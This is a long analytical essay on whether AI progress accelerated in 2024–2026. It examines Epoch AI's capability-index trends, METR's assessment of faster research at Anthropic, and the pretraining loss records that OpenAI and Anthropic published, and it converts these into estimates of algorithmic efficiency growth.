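Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early part of a data series, used it to predict the scores of models released in the next six months, and measured the error. It then added one more observation to the fit and repeated the procedure until the data ran out. For the ECI, the first fit used models up to June 2024. Testing predictions is useful because a curve with unnecessary bends may fit past data very well but will tend to predict later data badly.

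Epoch AI tried eight candidate trends on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code. The candidates were a single straight line, a line that could change slope once, separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and five curves that steepen gradually. The most extreme of these curves was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

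On the first three measures, the separate lines predicted best. Reasoning models started at a higher level than other models and improved 2 to 3 times as fast. The result held for four ways of preparing the data, including one that spread progress evenly between releases so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress.

The evidence for some acceleration is stronger than the evidence for this particular form of it. On any one measure, several of the steepening curves predicted about as well, and Epoch AI says it can't pin down a precise growth rate. So the data don't clearly distinguish a single change to a new steady pace from an ongoing, gradual acceleration. The separate lines also had an advantage because Epoch AI specified which models were reasoning models, while the other curves used only dates. Epoch AI checked how easily the ranking changed by leaving out single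 observations or blocks of data, and describes this check as approximate rather than a formal statistical test.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, since a single straight line fitted its data best. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so its analysis could have missed a real acceleration.

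Epoch AI is cautious about extending the finding to other tasks. The three measures that accelerated consist mostly of programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Progress may not have accelerated as much on tasks that are harder to check. This also limits comparison with the earlier estimates based on pretraining loss, because the compute needed for competition mathematics could fall greatly while the compute needed to predict Wikipedia articles falls only modestly.

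Epoch AI later refitted the two lines to ECI data from 1 September 2026. The best reasoning models improved by 14 points a year and the best non-reasoning models by 6. The reasoning line runs through 13 record-setting models from September 2024 to June 2026, and Epoch AI describes the advance over that period as linear.

### Did the break come before reasoning models?

The fitted break in the ECI falls in April 2024, before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September. If the pace really changed in April, those releases can't have caused the change.

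The early date could come from the fitting method, though, because two straight lines that have to meet can't represent a sudden jump. If scores jump when reasoning models appear and then climb faster, the steeper line has to start before the jump to pass through the later points.

Epoch AI's separate lines show how large this effect could be. On 12 September 2024, the line for reasoning models stood at 137.3 and the line for other models at 132.6. The reasoning line rises about 7.8 points a year faster, so the two lines would cross about seven months earlier, in February 2024, if extended backwards. A method that requires the lines to meet could therefore date the break to early 2024 even if nothing changed until September.

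The scores of models without reasoning training point the other way, because these models also seem to have improved faster from early 2024. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus scored only 126.5 in February 2024. Over the next year, the best score among such models rose by 11 points, to 137.6 for GPT-4.5. But the evidence for a slow first year depends heavily on GPT-4's March score, which has a 90% interval of 120.8 to 130.1. The version that OpenAI released in June 2023 scored 121.9. If the true level in March was closer to that, the first year's gain was about 4.5 points instead of 0.3.

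The line between reasoning and non-reasoning models isn't sharp either. Epoch AI notes that developers made several related changes within a few months: they used more reinforcement learning, trained models to write out their reasoning, and gave them more compute for answering. Companies may have been using more reinforcement learning before releasing any model that reasons at length. If so, reinforcement learning could still be the main cause of a break in the spring of 2024. The date is too uncertain to decide between these explanations.

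### Anthropic's models since October 2025

The evidence for a more recent acceleration comes mainly from one company. Between August and October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen people and examined internal data. They published their conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

METR's central estimate is that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3x or 3x. That range is METR's judgement based on all the evidence, not a computed confidence interval.

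The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes scores for unreleased models. METR estimated that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggests this figure may be lower because the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

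The two indices may also measure different abilities. Todd guesses in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's AECI contains more coding and more tasks in which a model works independently, while mathematics has more influence on Epoch AI's ECI at the high end. If so, a company that concentrated on coding agents would appear to speed up more on the AECI than on the ECI.

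Critics have asked whether the AECI shows a change of slope at all. The dispute concerns Mythos, a family of models that Anthropic introduced as larger than its earlier Opus family. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos and no other change of pace, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out because they continue the steeper trend. An earlier estimate without the newest internal models was about 1.7x.

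The pseudonymous forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with several other trend lines in *dprkay's Shortform*. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also matches the data well. If the steeper slope starts ten weeks after the jump, to give researchers time to use the new model, it is 1.69 times the old one. dprkay notes that the error bars are very large.

The distinction matters for efficiency because a larger model can produce a jump through compute alone. METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. That makes better algorithms a more likely explanation than they were for the 2024 break, where no outsider had such data. But as dprkay observes, the statement may concern the slope over the whole period, in which case Mythos itself could still have used more compute than the trend would predict.

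Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers progress faster. METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI systems doing research, but its reasons are redacted. One Anthropic researcher preferred another explanation, which appears in the report only as a redacted non-AI factor. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them.

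### One speed-up at each company

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts that began in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI and Anthropic sped up at different times. On this account, OpenAI sped up about twofold in 2024 and took over the frontier, while Anthropic continued at its old pace until late 2025, when it sped up twofold and caught up. The frontier is therefore not moving four times as fast as in 2023, as it would be if its pace had doubled both times, and the record for the whole industry shows only the first speed-up clearly.

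One can test the argument against the scores Epoch AI published in September 2026. The rates below are based on only the first and last models in each period, so they are rougher than fitted trends.

| Series | Earlier period | Points a year | Later period | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's best model | February 2024 to September 2025 | 13 | September 2025 to June 2026 | 22 |
| OpenAI's standard reasoning models | December 2024 to August 2025 | 11.5 | August 2025 to July 2026 | 12 |
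| Best model from any company | February 2024 to October 2025 | 15 | October 2025 to June 2026 | 18 |

Anthropic's scores show no break in 2024. They rose by about 12 points a year up to October 2024 and by 13.5 points a year from then until September 2025. OpenAI's best score rose by only 3 points between March 2023 and August 2024, then by more than 7 with the release of o1-mini. The scores of OpenAI's standard models rose at a steady pace afterwards. These patterns fit nostalgebraist's account.

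The comparison for the whole industry is less robust. Its later rate is 1.2 times the earlier one, but no model in the data beat the June record before 1 September. Including those months lowers the later rate to about 13.5 points a year, slightly below the earlier one. Part of the frontier's rise also came from OpenAI's Pro versions. GPT-5 Pro scored only 0.3 points more than GPT-5, while GPT-5.5 Pro scored 3 points more than GPT-5.5. These gaps are uncertain because the scores have intervals of roughly 3 points either way, but the best score can rise faster because the most expensive way of answering has improved.

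nostalgebraist's account would also explain why METR's estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included other developers. OpenAI had already sped up by the time METR's baseline period was well under way, so the baseline for all companies was steeper than the one for Anthropic.

The cause of Anthropic's break is less clear. nostalgebraist suggests that it was the same large-scale reinforcement learning that had sped up OpenAI, which Anthropic adopted a year later. METR partly agrees, since it thinks that causes other than AI assistance probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. But Anthropic had released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about eight months before the break. For nostalgebraist's explanation to hold, the break would have to come from a later increase in the scale of this training, and public information doesn't show when Anthropic scaled it up.

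If coding agents were the main cause, one might expect OpenAI to have sped up in 2026 too, because its researchers use them. Its standard models show no speedup up to July. But *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports a sharp break in OpenAI's pretraining loss in February 2026, and such an improvement could take months to reach released models. Epoch AI's data end too early to settle the question.

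### METR's capability update

METR has also extended its time-horizon measurements. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on abilities that matter for AI research. They added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take humans far longer than those in the original set.

According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities have continued to improve exponentially. Steady exponential growth is a straight line on Epoch AI's logarithmic scale, so this result gives no sign of another break after 2024. It doesn't contradict METR's findings at Anthropic, which depend partly on the company's unreleased models.

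Models did much worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. These results support Epoch AI's warning that the acceleration may be limited to tasks with checkable answers, although weak performance at one time doesn't show how fast models are improving.

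Measuring very capable models can also produce false breaks in the trend. Once a model completes nearly every task in a set, its time horizon depends on a few of the longest ones. Adding longer tasks solves this problem, but if the new tasks are easier or harder for AI than their human completion times imply, the trend will bend when models reach them, even if the pace of research has not changed.

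### From capability slopes to efficiency growth

An analyst can convert ECI slopes into efficiency growth rates by the same reasoning as for Ho and colleagues' capability scale. Let s be the yearly rise in ECI points, p the points gained from ten times as much training compute with the same algorithms, and g the factor by which training compute grows in a year. Then:

efficiency growth rate = 10^(s/p) / g

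The term 10^(s/p) is the yearly growth in effective compute.

The value of p is poorly known. Meta trained the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 on the same amount of text, so the larger one took about ten times as much compute. They score 98.4 and 113.6, which makes p about 15. The smallest and largest Llama 3.1 models differ about 50-fold in compute but by only 13.6 points, which makes p about 8. The largest Llama 3.1 model scores 129, over 30 points below the best models of 2026, and none of these Llama models is a reasoning model.

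Applying the formula to Epoch AI's slopes of 6 and 14 points a year gives very different answers:

| Assumptions | Models without reasoning training | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| p = 8, compute grows 4.5x a year throughout | 1.2x a year | 12x a year |
| p = 15, compute grows 4.5x a year throughout | 0.6x a year | 1.9x a year |
| p = 8, compute grows 2x a year, then 10x | 2.8x a year | 5.6x a year |

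The 0.6x in the second row would mean algorithms got worse, so at least one of the assumptions in that row must be wrong for the earlier models. Still, efficiency growth is faster for reasoning models in every row. Compute could explain the whole change in slope only if its growth had risen from 4.5x a year to 45x with p at 8, or to 15x with p at 15.

Growth that fast is hard to believe for total training compute over nearly two years, but easier to believe for reinforcement learning alone, which started from a small base, and for the compute used in answering, which the formula leaves out. An analyst would need to know how much compute each leading model used for reinforcement learning and how each scored when limited to the same compute per answer. A constant p is also an assumption. If each tenfold increase in compute brings more points at higher levels of the index, the slope can steepen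 with no change in algorithms or in the growth of compute.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, does a similar calculation for Anthropic. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. If effective compute grows twice as fast and the growth of training compute does not speed up, algorithms have to supply all of the extra growth. Cotra estimates that algorithmic gains would then need to come about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, meaning that the halving time would shrink by that factor.

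The implied yearly rates of efficiency growth are extremely high. If Anthropic's training compute grew 4.5x a year and its efficiency 6x before October 2025, its effective compute grew 27x a year. If capability then rose twice as fast, effective compute would grow by 27 squared, or 729x, a year. With compute still growing 4.5x, efficiency would have to grow about 160x a year, which means a halving time of 1.6 months instead of 4.6. If capability rose only 1.3 times as fast as before, the lower end of METR's range, efficiency would have to grow 16x a year.

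These figures assume that AECI scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, and that the compute used to answer questions contributed nothing extra. METR was better placed to do this calculation than anyone else outside Anthropic, because Anthropic gave it data on training compute for pretraining and reinforcement learning. METR has published a conclusion about the growth of that compute, but not a growth rate for efficiency.

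## Pretraining loss records from OpenAI and Anthropic

In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published the pretraining loss of their models over more than three years, data that developers rarely share. Ho and colleagues used loss for their language-model estimates up to 2023, so these records provide much the same measure for two leading companies in later years. They also avoid the changing benchmarks and longer answers that complicate capability scores. But neither company said how much compute each model took to train, and without those figures a fall in loss can't be converted into an efficiency growth rate.

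### OpenAI's record

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants AI companies to adopt pretraining loss as a shared measure for safety standards. As a first step, he published OpenAI's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). All the models were tested on the same sample of OpenAI's internal source code.

A company's internal code makes a good test because the company knows it isn't on the public internet, where a model could have seen it in training. OpenAI staff quoted in *GPT 4.5* call OpenAI's internal code their best held-out test and joke that a model is its loss on that code.

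Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities the model assigns to each correct next token. The typical probability (the geometric mean) is therefore e^(−loss).

| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 0.904 | 40% |
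| o3 | 0.902 | 41% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

The figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are from KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), a German report on Pachocki's post. The other figures are from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

The loss barely changed for most of the period. GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, Don't Worry About the Vase. Steady improvement resumed with GPT-5.3.

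The 13 models may also come from fewer than 13 pretraining runs. GPT-4o and o1 have almost identical losses, as one would expect if OpenAI built both on the same pretrained model.

### The change of slope in February 2026

Cotra, Denain and their METR colleague Tom Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the OpenAI data, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give ratios of roughly 4 to 10, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish article on METR's work.

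Under scaling laws, each doubling of effective compute removes the same proportion of the loss that remains above the minimum, so steady growth in effective compute should lower loss by less each year. A straight-line decline in loss that suddenly steepens is therefore a larger departure from the expected pattern than the ratio of the slopes suggests.

However, the earlier slope averages two very different periods. Loss fell by about 0.08, or at least 0.06 a year, between GPT-3.5 (2022) and GPT-4 (March 2023). It then fell by only about 0.008, or 0.004 a year, between GPT-4 and o3, which came a little over two years later. The sevenfold acceleration comes largely from comparing the later slope with this flat period. From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, a span that includes both the flat period and the steep fall after it, loss fell by an average of 0.041 a year.

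### Converting loss to efficiency growth

The conversion starts from a scaling law in which loss depends on effective compute:

L − E = k × C_eff^(−a)

L and E are the loss and its minimum, as before, k is a constant, and a determines how quickly loss falls as effective compute (C_eff) grows. Taking logarithms and then the rate of change over time gives:

growth rate of C_eff = −(1/a) × d ln(L − E)/dt = s / (a × (L − E))

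Here s is the yearly fall in loss. The result is a continuous growth rate, so the yearly factor is e raised to that rate. Effective compute includes actual compute, so an analyst must then subtract the growth rate of actual compute, or equivalently divide the yearly factor for effective compute by the yearly factor for actual compute.

With invented values of L = 0.9, a = 0.1 and E = 0.5, the growth rate before February 2026 is 0.022 / (0.1 × 0.4) = 0.55, or 1.7x a year. Afterwards it is 0.156 / (0.1 × 0.4) = 3.9, or 49x a year. If E is 0 instead, the same slopes give 1.3x and 5.7x a year.

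Nobody knows the true minimum loss, E. KIberblick lists this among the limitations Pachocki acknowledges, since small improvements near the minimum would be large advances. OpenAI's record shows only that E is below 0.732, because one model has reached that level.

The exponent is also uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues got 0.093 from small transformers. Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected constants for the Chinchilla law imply about 0.18 when a developer balances model size and data. Neither figure is for code. The table shows the effect of both assumptions at a loss of 0.9.

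| E | a | Fall in loss per doubling of effective compute | Effective compute growth before February 2026 | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.062 | 1.3x a year | 5.7x a year |
| 0 | 0.18 | 0.112 | 1.1x a year | 2.6x a year |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.028 | 1.7x a year | 49x a year |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.050 | 1.4x a year | 8.7x a year |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.014 | 3.0x a year | 2,400x a year |

The last figure is absurd, but we can't rule it out from the loss record alone. The middle column suggests a way to narrow the range. E and a affect the answer only through a × (L − E), which determines how much loss falls when effective compute doubles. A company that has trained one design at several sizes can measure this directly, without knowing E. OpenAI could remove most of the uncertainty about effective compute by publishing that number.

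Outsiders can also tell that some combinations are less likely than others. When two scaling curves fit the same data about equally well, the one with the higher E usually has the higher a. The first and fourth rows are therefore more likely to describe the same real curve than the second and third are. The first and fourth give 5.7x and 8.7x a year, which differ much less than the 2.6x and 49x from the second and third.

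OpenAI's past models don't provide a reliable check. According to staff quoted in *GPT 4.5*, each whole number in the GPT series conventionally stands for a 100-fold increase. If this refers to effective compute, each half step is about a 10-fold increase. Loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and by 0.034 from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. A scaling law through these three points would put the minimum loss at about 0.85, but later models have gone well below that. The half steps were probably unequal, or something else about the models or the measurement changed.

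Estimates of efficiency growth depend as much on actual compute as on the minimum loss, E. If OpenAI held its pretraining compute constant until February 2026 and then increased it 4.5x a year, efficiency growth with a = 0.1 and E = 0 would be about 1.3x a year both before and after that date, and larger training runs would explain the entire change of slope. With E = 0.5, efficiency growth would rise from 1.7x to 11x a year. The record is therefore consistent with either no acceleration in efficiency growth or a very large one.

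If compute had already been growing 4.5x a year before 2026, every row of the table would imply that OpenAI's pretraining methods became less efficient in those years. More likely, OpenAI's pretraining runs grew much more slowly than that. Raschka writes that he would like to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. That plot would settle the question.

### Two years of research released at once

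The pseudonymous forum user gw (*gw's Shortform*, 2026) thinks that public information explains most of the change. In gw's view, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary research at once, and used computing capacity that had grown in the meantime.

The main evidence is a remark by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, that a model codenamed Spud was two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. Spud dates from about March 2026, close to the break in METR's fit. gw estimates that five to six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2. The largest training runs last three to four months by outside estimates, so OpenAI had time for a few successive and perhaps overlapping increases in scale.

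gw doesn't claim that this is definitely what happened, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat and thinks METR was wrong to leave it out of its analysis. The flat losses from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 fit the account well. GPT-4.5 fits less well, because OpenAI did complete at least one larger pretraining run during the supposed stall.

If gw is right, the efficiency of OpenAI's released models improved unusually fast in 2026, but its researchers weren't necessarily making discoveries any faster. The average since GPT-4 would then be a better guide to the pace of research. With a = 0.1 and a loss of 0.9, a fall in loss of 0.041 a year means effective compute grew 1.6x a year if E is 0 and 2.8x if E is 0.5. Both figures include any growth from using more hardware. Larger runs could also have added scale-dependent gains.

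If this account is right, loss will fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog. The unreleased November model's loss is 0.029 below GPT-6.2 Astra's, so the slowdown had not started by November. A backlog could still explain a few more months of rapid improvement, but it could not easily explain another year or more.

The rival explanation is that research itself sped up, possibly with help from AI systems. METR concluded that this had happened at Anthropic, but its evidence is mostly redacted. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki describes OpenAI's losses as falling much faster in 2026. He also thinks a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, is conceivable as soon as 2027. Because he places the most dramatic effect in the future, it is less likely to explain the drop in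 losses in early 2026, though AI systems could still have made a smaller contribution by then.

### Tokenizers, test data and training data

Some of the pattern could come from the measurement. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but unlikely, and notes that OpenAI admits the held-out sample is small.

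Mowshowitz also mentions a concern about tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Loss is an average per token, so a tokenizer that produces fewer, longer tokens raises the loss even if the model predicts the whole text equally well. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a tokenizer called cl100k, and OpenAI switched to o200k with GPT-4o. It isn't clear whether the published figures correct for this change.

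If the new tokenizer splits OpenAI's code into 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to 0.859 with the old tokenizer, and GPT-4o would have improved on GPT-4 by about 0.05 instead of 0.006. A correction of that size would reduce METR's ratio from 7 to about 4, but it would not remove the break, because OpenAI switched tokenizers in 2024 and loss started to fall quickly in 2026. A tokenizer change could explain the steep fall only if OpenAI had switched again in 2026, to a tokenizer that splits the code into more tokens.

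The small sample probably matters less when comparing models, because every model predicts the same code and an unusually easy or difficult passage affects all of them. It is less clear whether the sample represents other text. A developer could lower loss on code by training on more code, and the improvement on ordinary prose might be much smaller. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training data as one of the unglamorous choices that may bring further gains.

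Training data may account for much of the progress in pretraining generally. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of publicly known training methods from each year between 2019 and 2025 and public datasets from each year. At 10^19 FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and better methods by a factor of 3.7. If the two factors multiply, the combined reduction is 44x over six years, or 1.9x a year.

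Patel and Han compared their models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because they thought loss on a single fixed dataset would be misleading for models trained on different data. The same objection applies to OpenAI's record, because the test stayed the same between 2022 and 2026 while the training data surely changed.

Routine training choices can also shift loss. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) is Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, written by the company's chief science officer. According to 机器之心, its examples include when the learning rate falls near the end of pretraining, whether the model also trains on secondary objectives, and whether the test data are formatted differently from the training data. Each can make loss look worse without weakening the finished model. Kaplan is concerned that companies could exploit this under a limit on loss, but innocent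 changes in training could distort a historical record in the same way.

### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan's article includes Anthropic's own losses since Claude 1. 机器之心 lists these values, with scores on Anthropic's capability index, the AECI, for some of the models:

| Model | Date | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
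| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

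Anthropic's losses are far lower than OpenAI's, but that doesn't show its models are better, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan as saying that only the shapes of the curves can be compared.

Anthropic's loss curve steepened much less than OpenAI's. Loss fell by 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, then by 0.043 a year, about twice as fast, from Mythos Preview to the unreleased November model. Techkoll reports that METR also says Anthropic's loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than OpenAI's. METR suggests that part of the difference may come from the earlier years, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat and Anthropic's kept falling.

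Comparing percentages supports this suggestion. Anthropic's loss fell about 7% a year before April 2026 and about 18% a year afterwards. For OpenAI, METR's two slopes are equivalent to declines of about 2% and 17% a year at a loss of 0.9. The two companies' recent rates are nearly the same, but their earlier rates differ widely. With E = 0 and a = 0.1, Anthropic's effective compute would have grown about 2x a year and then 6x, compared with 1.3x and 5.7x at OpenAI. The similarity in recent rates could be a coincidence, because the minimum loss may be a different fraction of the total on each company's test data.

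The evidence for any acceleration at Anthropic also depends heavily on its unreleased models. Between Mythos Preview in April and Opus 5.5 in September, loss fell at a rate of 0.017 a year, no faster than before. However, the Opus models are smaller than the Mythos models and would normally have a higher loss.

Mixing released and unreleased models can by itself put a bend in the curve, because only the released models appear on it some months after the company finished training them. If Anthropic released the November model three months later, the fall since Mythos Preview would be 0.030 a year instead of 0.043, and the acceleration would shrink from about 2x to 1.5x. METR avoided this problem in its analysis of OpenAI by leaving out the unreleased model.

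The milder bend at Anthropic is some evidence for gw's account, since a method or tool that sped up research across the industry should have affected both companies. But a stall at OpenAI can't explain why Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster. A modest general acceleration plus a backlog at OpenAI would fit both curves.

### Training runs below 10^26 FLOP

Kaplan also says that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. Outsiders have typically overestimated how much compute these models took. He says algorithmic progress accounts for most of the growth in model capabilities over the past few years, and that training compute has become a much poorer guide to capability than loss is.

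Many estimates of efficiency growth assume that leading companies' training compute rises 4.5x a year. At that rate, a developer that used 2 × 10^25 FLOP for its best model in early 2023 would have reached about 2 × 10^27 by early 2026. If it actually used 10^26, its compute grew only 1.7x a year. To produce the same growth in effective compute, efficiency growth would have to be 2.6 times the usual estimate, so 6x a year would become about 16x.

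The example uses an invented starting point because Anthropic has not published compute figures for its early models. If outsiders have overestimated the compute of recent models by a larger factor than that of older ones, they have underestimated recent efficiency growth. If they have overestimated every model's compute by the same factor, the growth rates are unaffected.

Kaplan's disclosure can be interpreted less dramatically, because his limit applies to the compute of a single training run. He also calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need a great deal of it for experiments, reinforcement learning and synthetic data (training text that other models generate). As with distillation, a small model trained on synthetic data can look very efficient because its training compute doesn't include that of the larger model that generated the data.

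Kaplan was also describing capability as a whole, and didn't say how much of the fall in pretraining loss came from algorithms or whether their contribution grew in 2026. An outsider would need to know the compute used for each model on the curve to answer either question.

### Equal loss, unequal capability

Some of the companies' models have nearly the same loss but very different capabilities. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which have capability scores of 127 and 149. He attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137.

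Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both have a pretraining loss of 0.279, but their AECI scores differ by 10.5 points. Among recent models, Anthropic's unreleased August model and Fable 5.2 have losses of 0.238 and 0.237, but Fable 5.2 scores 3.6 points higher. A flat loss curve in the years when developers were learning to train reasoning models therefore doesn't mean that algorithms as a whole stopped improving.

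Conversely, OpenAI's loss started to fall much faster in February 2026, but neither the ECI nor METR's capability index shows a break at that time. Kinniment, Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation in a METR research note on 5 December, which Techkoll summarises. A model's benchmark score depends on both how well it predicts text and how effectively it uses additional output tokens, for example to reason through a problem. Both indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so progress in either ability raises the score.

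On this hypothesis, OpenAI's models improved mainly by using output tokens better while loss was flat, and later improved more through pretraining. The combined pace could then stay roughly constant even though the loss curve bends sharply. METR describes the note as unfinished and less reviewed than its research reports.

OpenAI's AECI scores fit the idea. They rose by 22 points in the 11 months from GPT-4o's release to o3's, or 24 points a year, while loss hardly changed. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by 0.141, but the score rose by only about 17 points a year. This compares just three models, and the first interval includes the jump that came with reasoning training, so it doesn't show how the pace changed within 2026.

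According to 机器之心, Kaplan cites a finding that OpenAI's models can complete more tasks without written reasoning as their loss falls. This supports METR's hypothesis, because a model that writes out no reasoning has to rely mostly on what it learned in pretraining. A stronger test would be to run OpenAI's models since 2023 on the same benchmarks with a small, fixed limit on output tokens. If METR is right, those scores should start to rise faster in early 2026, even though scores with unlimited reasoning don't.

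## Comparing the estimates across periods

The loss records can't be compared with the other estimates because nobody outside the two companies knows how much compute each model took. The table below includes only studies that estimate how fast the compute needed for training falls. It leaves out prices and capability scores because both also reflect factors other than better algorithms.

| Study | Window | Domain | Quantity | Yearly factor | Halving time (months) | Range of yearly factor |
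|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | Images | Compute to match AlexNet | 1.7x | 16 | None given |
| Hernandez and Brown | 2014–2017 | Translation | Compute to match Seq2Seq | 3.9x | 6 | None given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | 2012 to early 2020s | Images | Compute for a given accuracy | 2.5x | 9 | 1.4x–10x (95%, from unrounded halving times of 25.4 and 3.55 months) |
| Ho and colleagues, March 2024 | 2012–2023 | Text | Pretraining compute for a given loss | 2.7x | 8.4 | 1.8x–6.3x (95%) |
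| Ho and colleagues, NeurIPS | 2012–2023 | Text | The same, several equations pooled | 3.0x | 7.5 | 1.5x–64x (90%) |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2012–2023 | Text | The same, at the growing scale of leading models | 2.1x | 11 | 1.8x–2.6x (one assumption varied) |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2012–2023 | Text | The same, at 10^18 FLOP | 1.6x | 18 | None given |
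| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | Text | Compute for given benchmark scores, at 10^19 FLOP | 1.9x | 13 | None given |
| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | 2019–2026 | Text | Training time of one small model | 1.6x | 18 | None given |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 2023–2025 | Benchmarks | Compute for a given capability, most capable models | 6x | 4.6 | 1x–50x (three 95% intervals combined) |
| MIRI, median | 2023–2025 | Benchmarks | Least compute that reaches a score | 16x | 3 | 2x–30,000x (across scores) |
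| MIRI, weighted average | 2023–2025 | Benchmarks | Least compute that reaches a score | 60x | 2 | 2x–30,000x (across scores) |

Every estimate above 4x a year comes from the benchmark scores of models released since 2023. Studies that hold compute or model size fixed find 1.6x to 1.9x a year, whether the period they cover ends in 2023 or 2026. The higher estimates therefore differ from the others in both period and method, and the table alone doesn't show how much of the gap is due to each.

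*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), which Epoch AI also lists, estimates growth of 3x a year, with a 95% interval of 2x to 40x. Recent studies that include some post-training therefore don't always have higher central estimates than older studies.

### What the intervals allow

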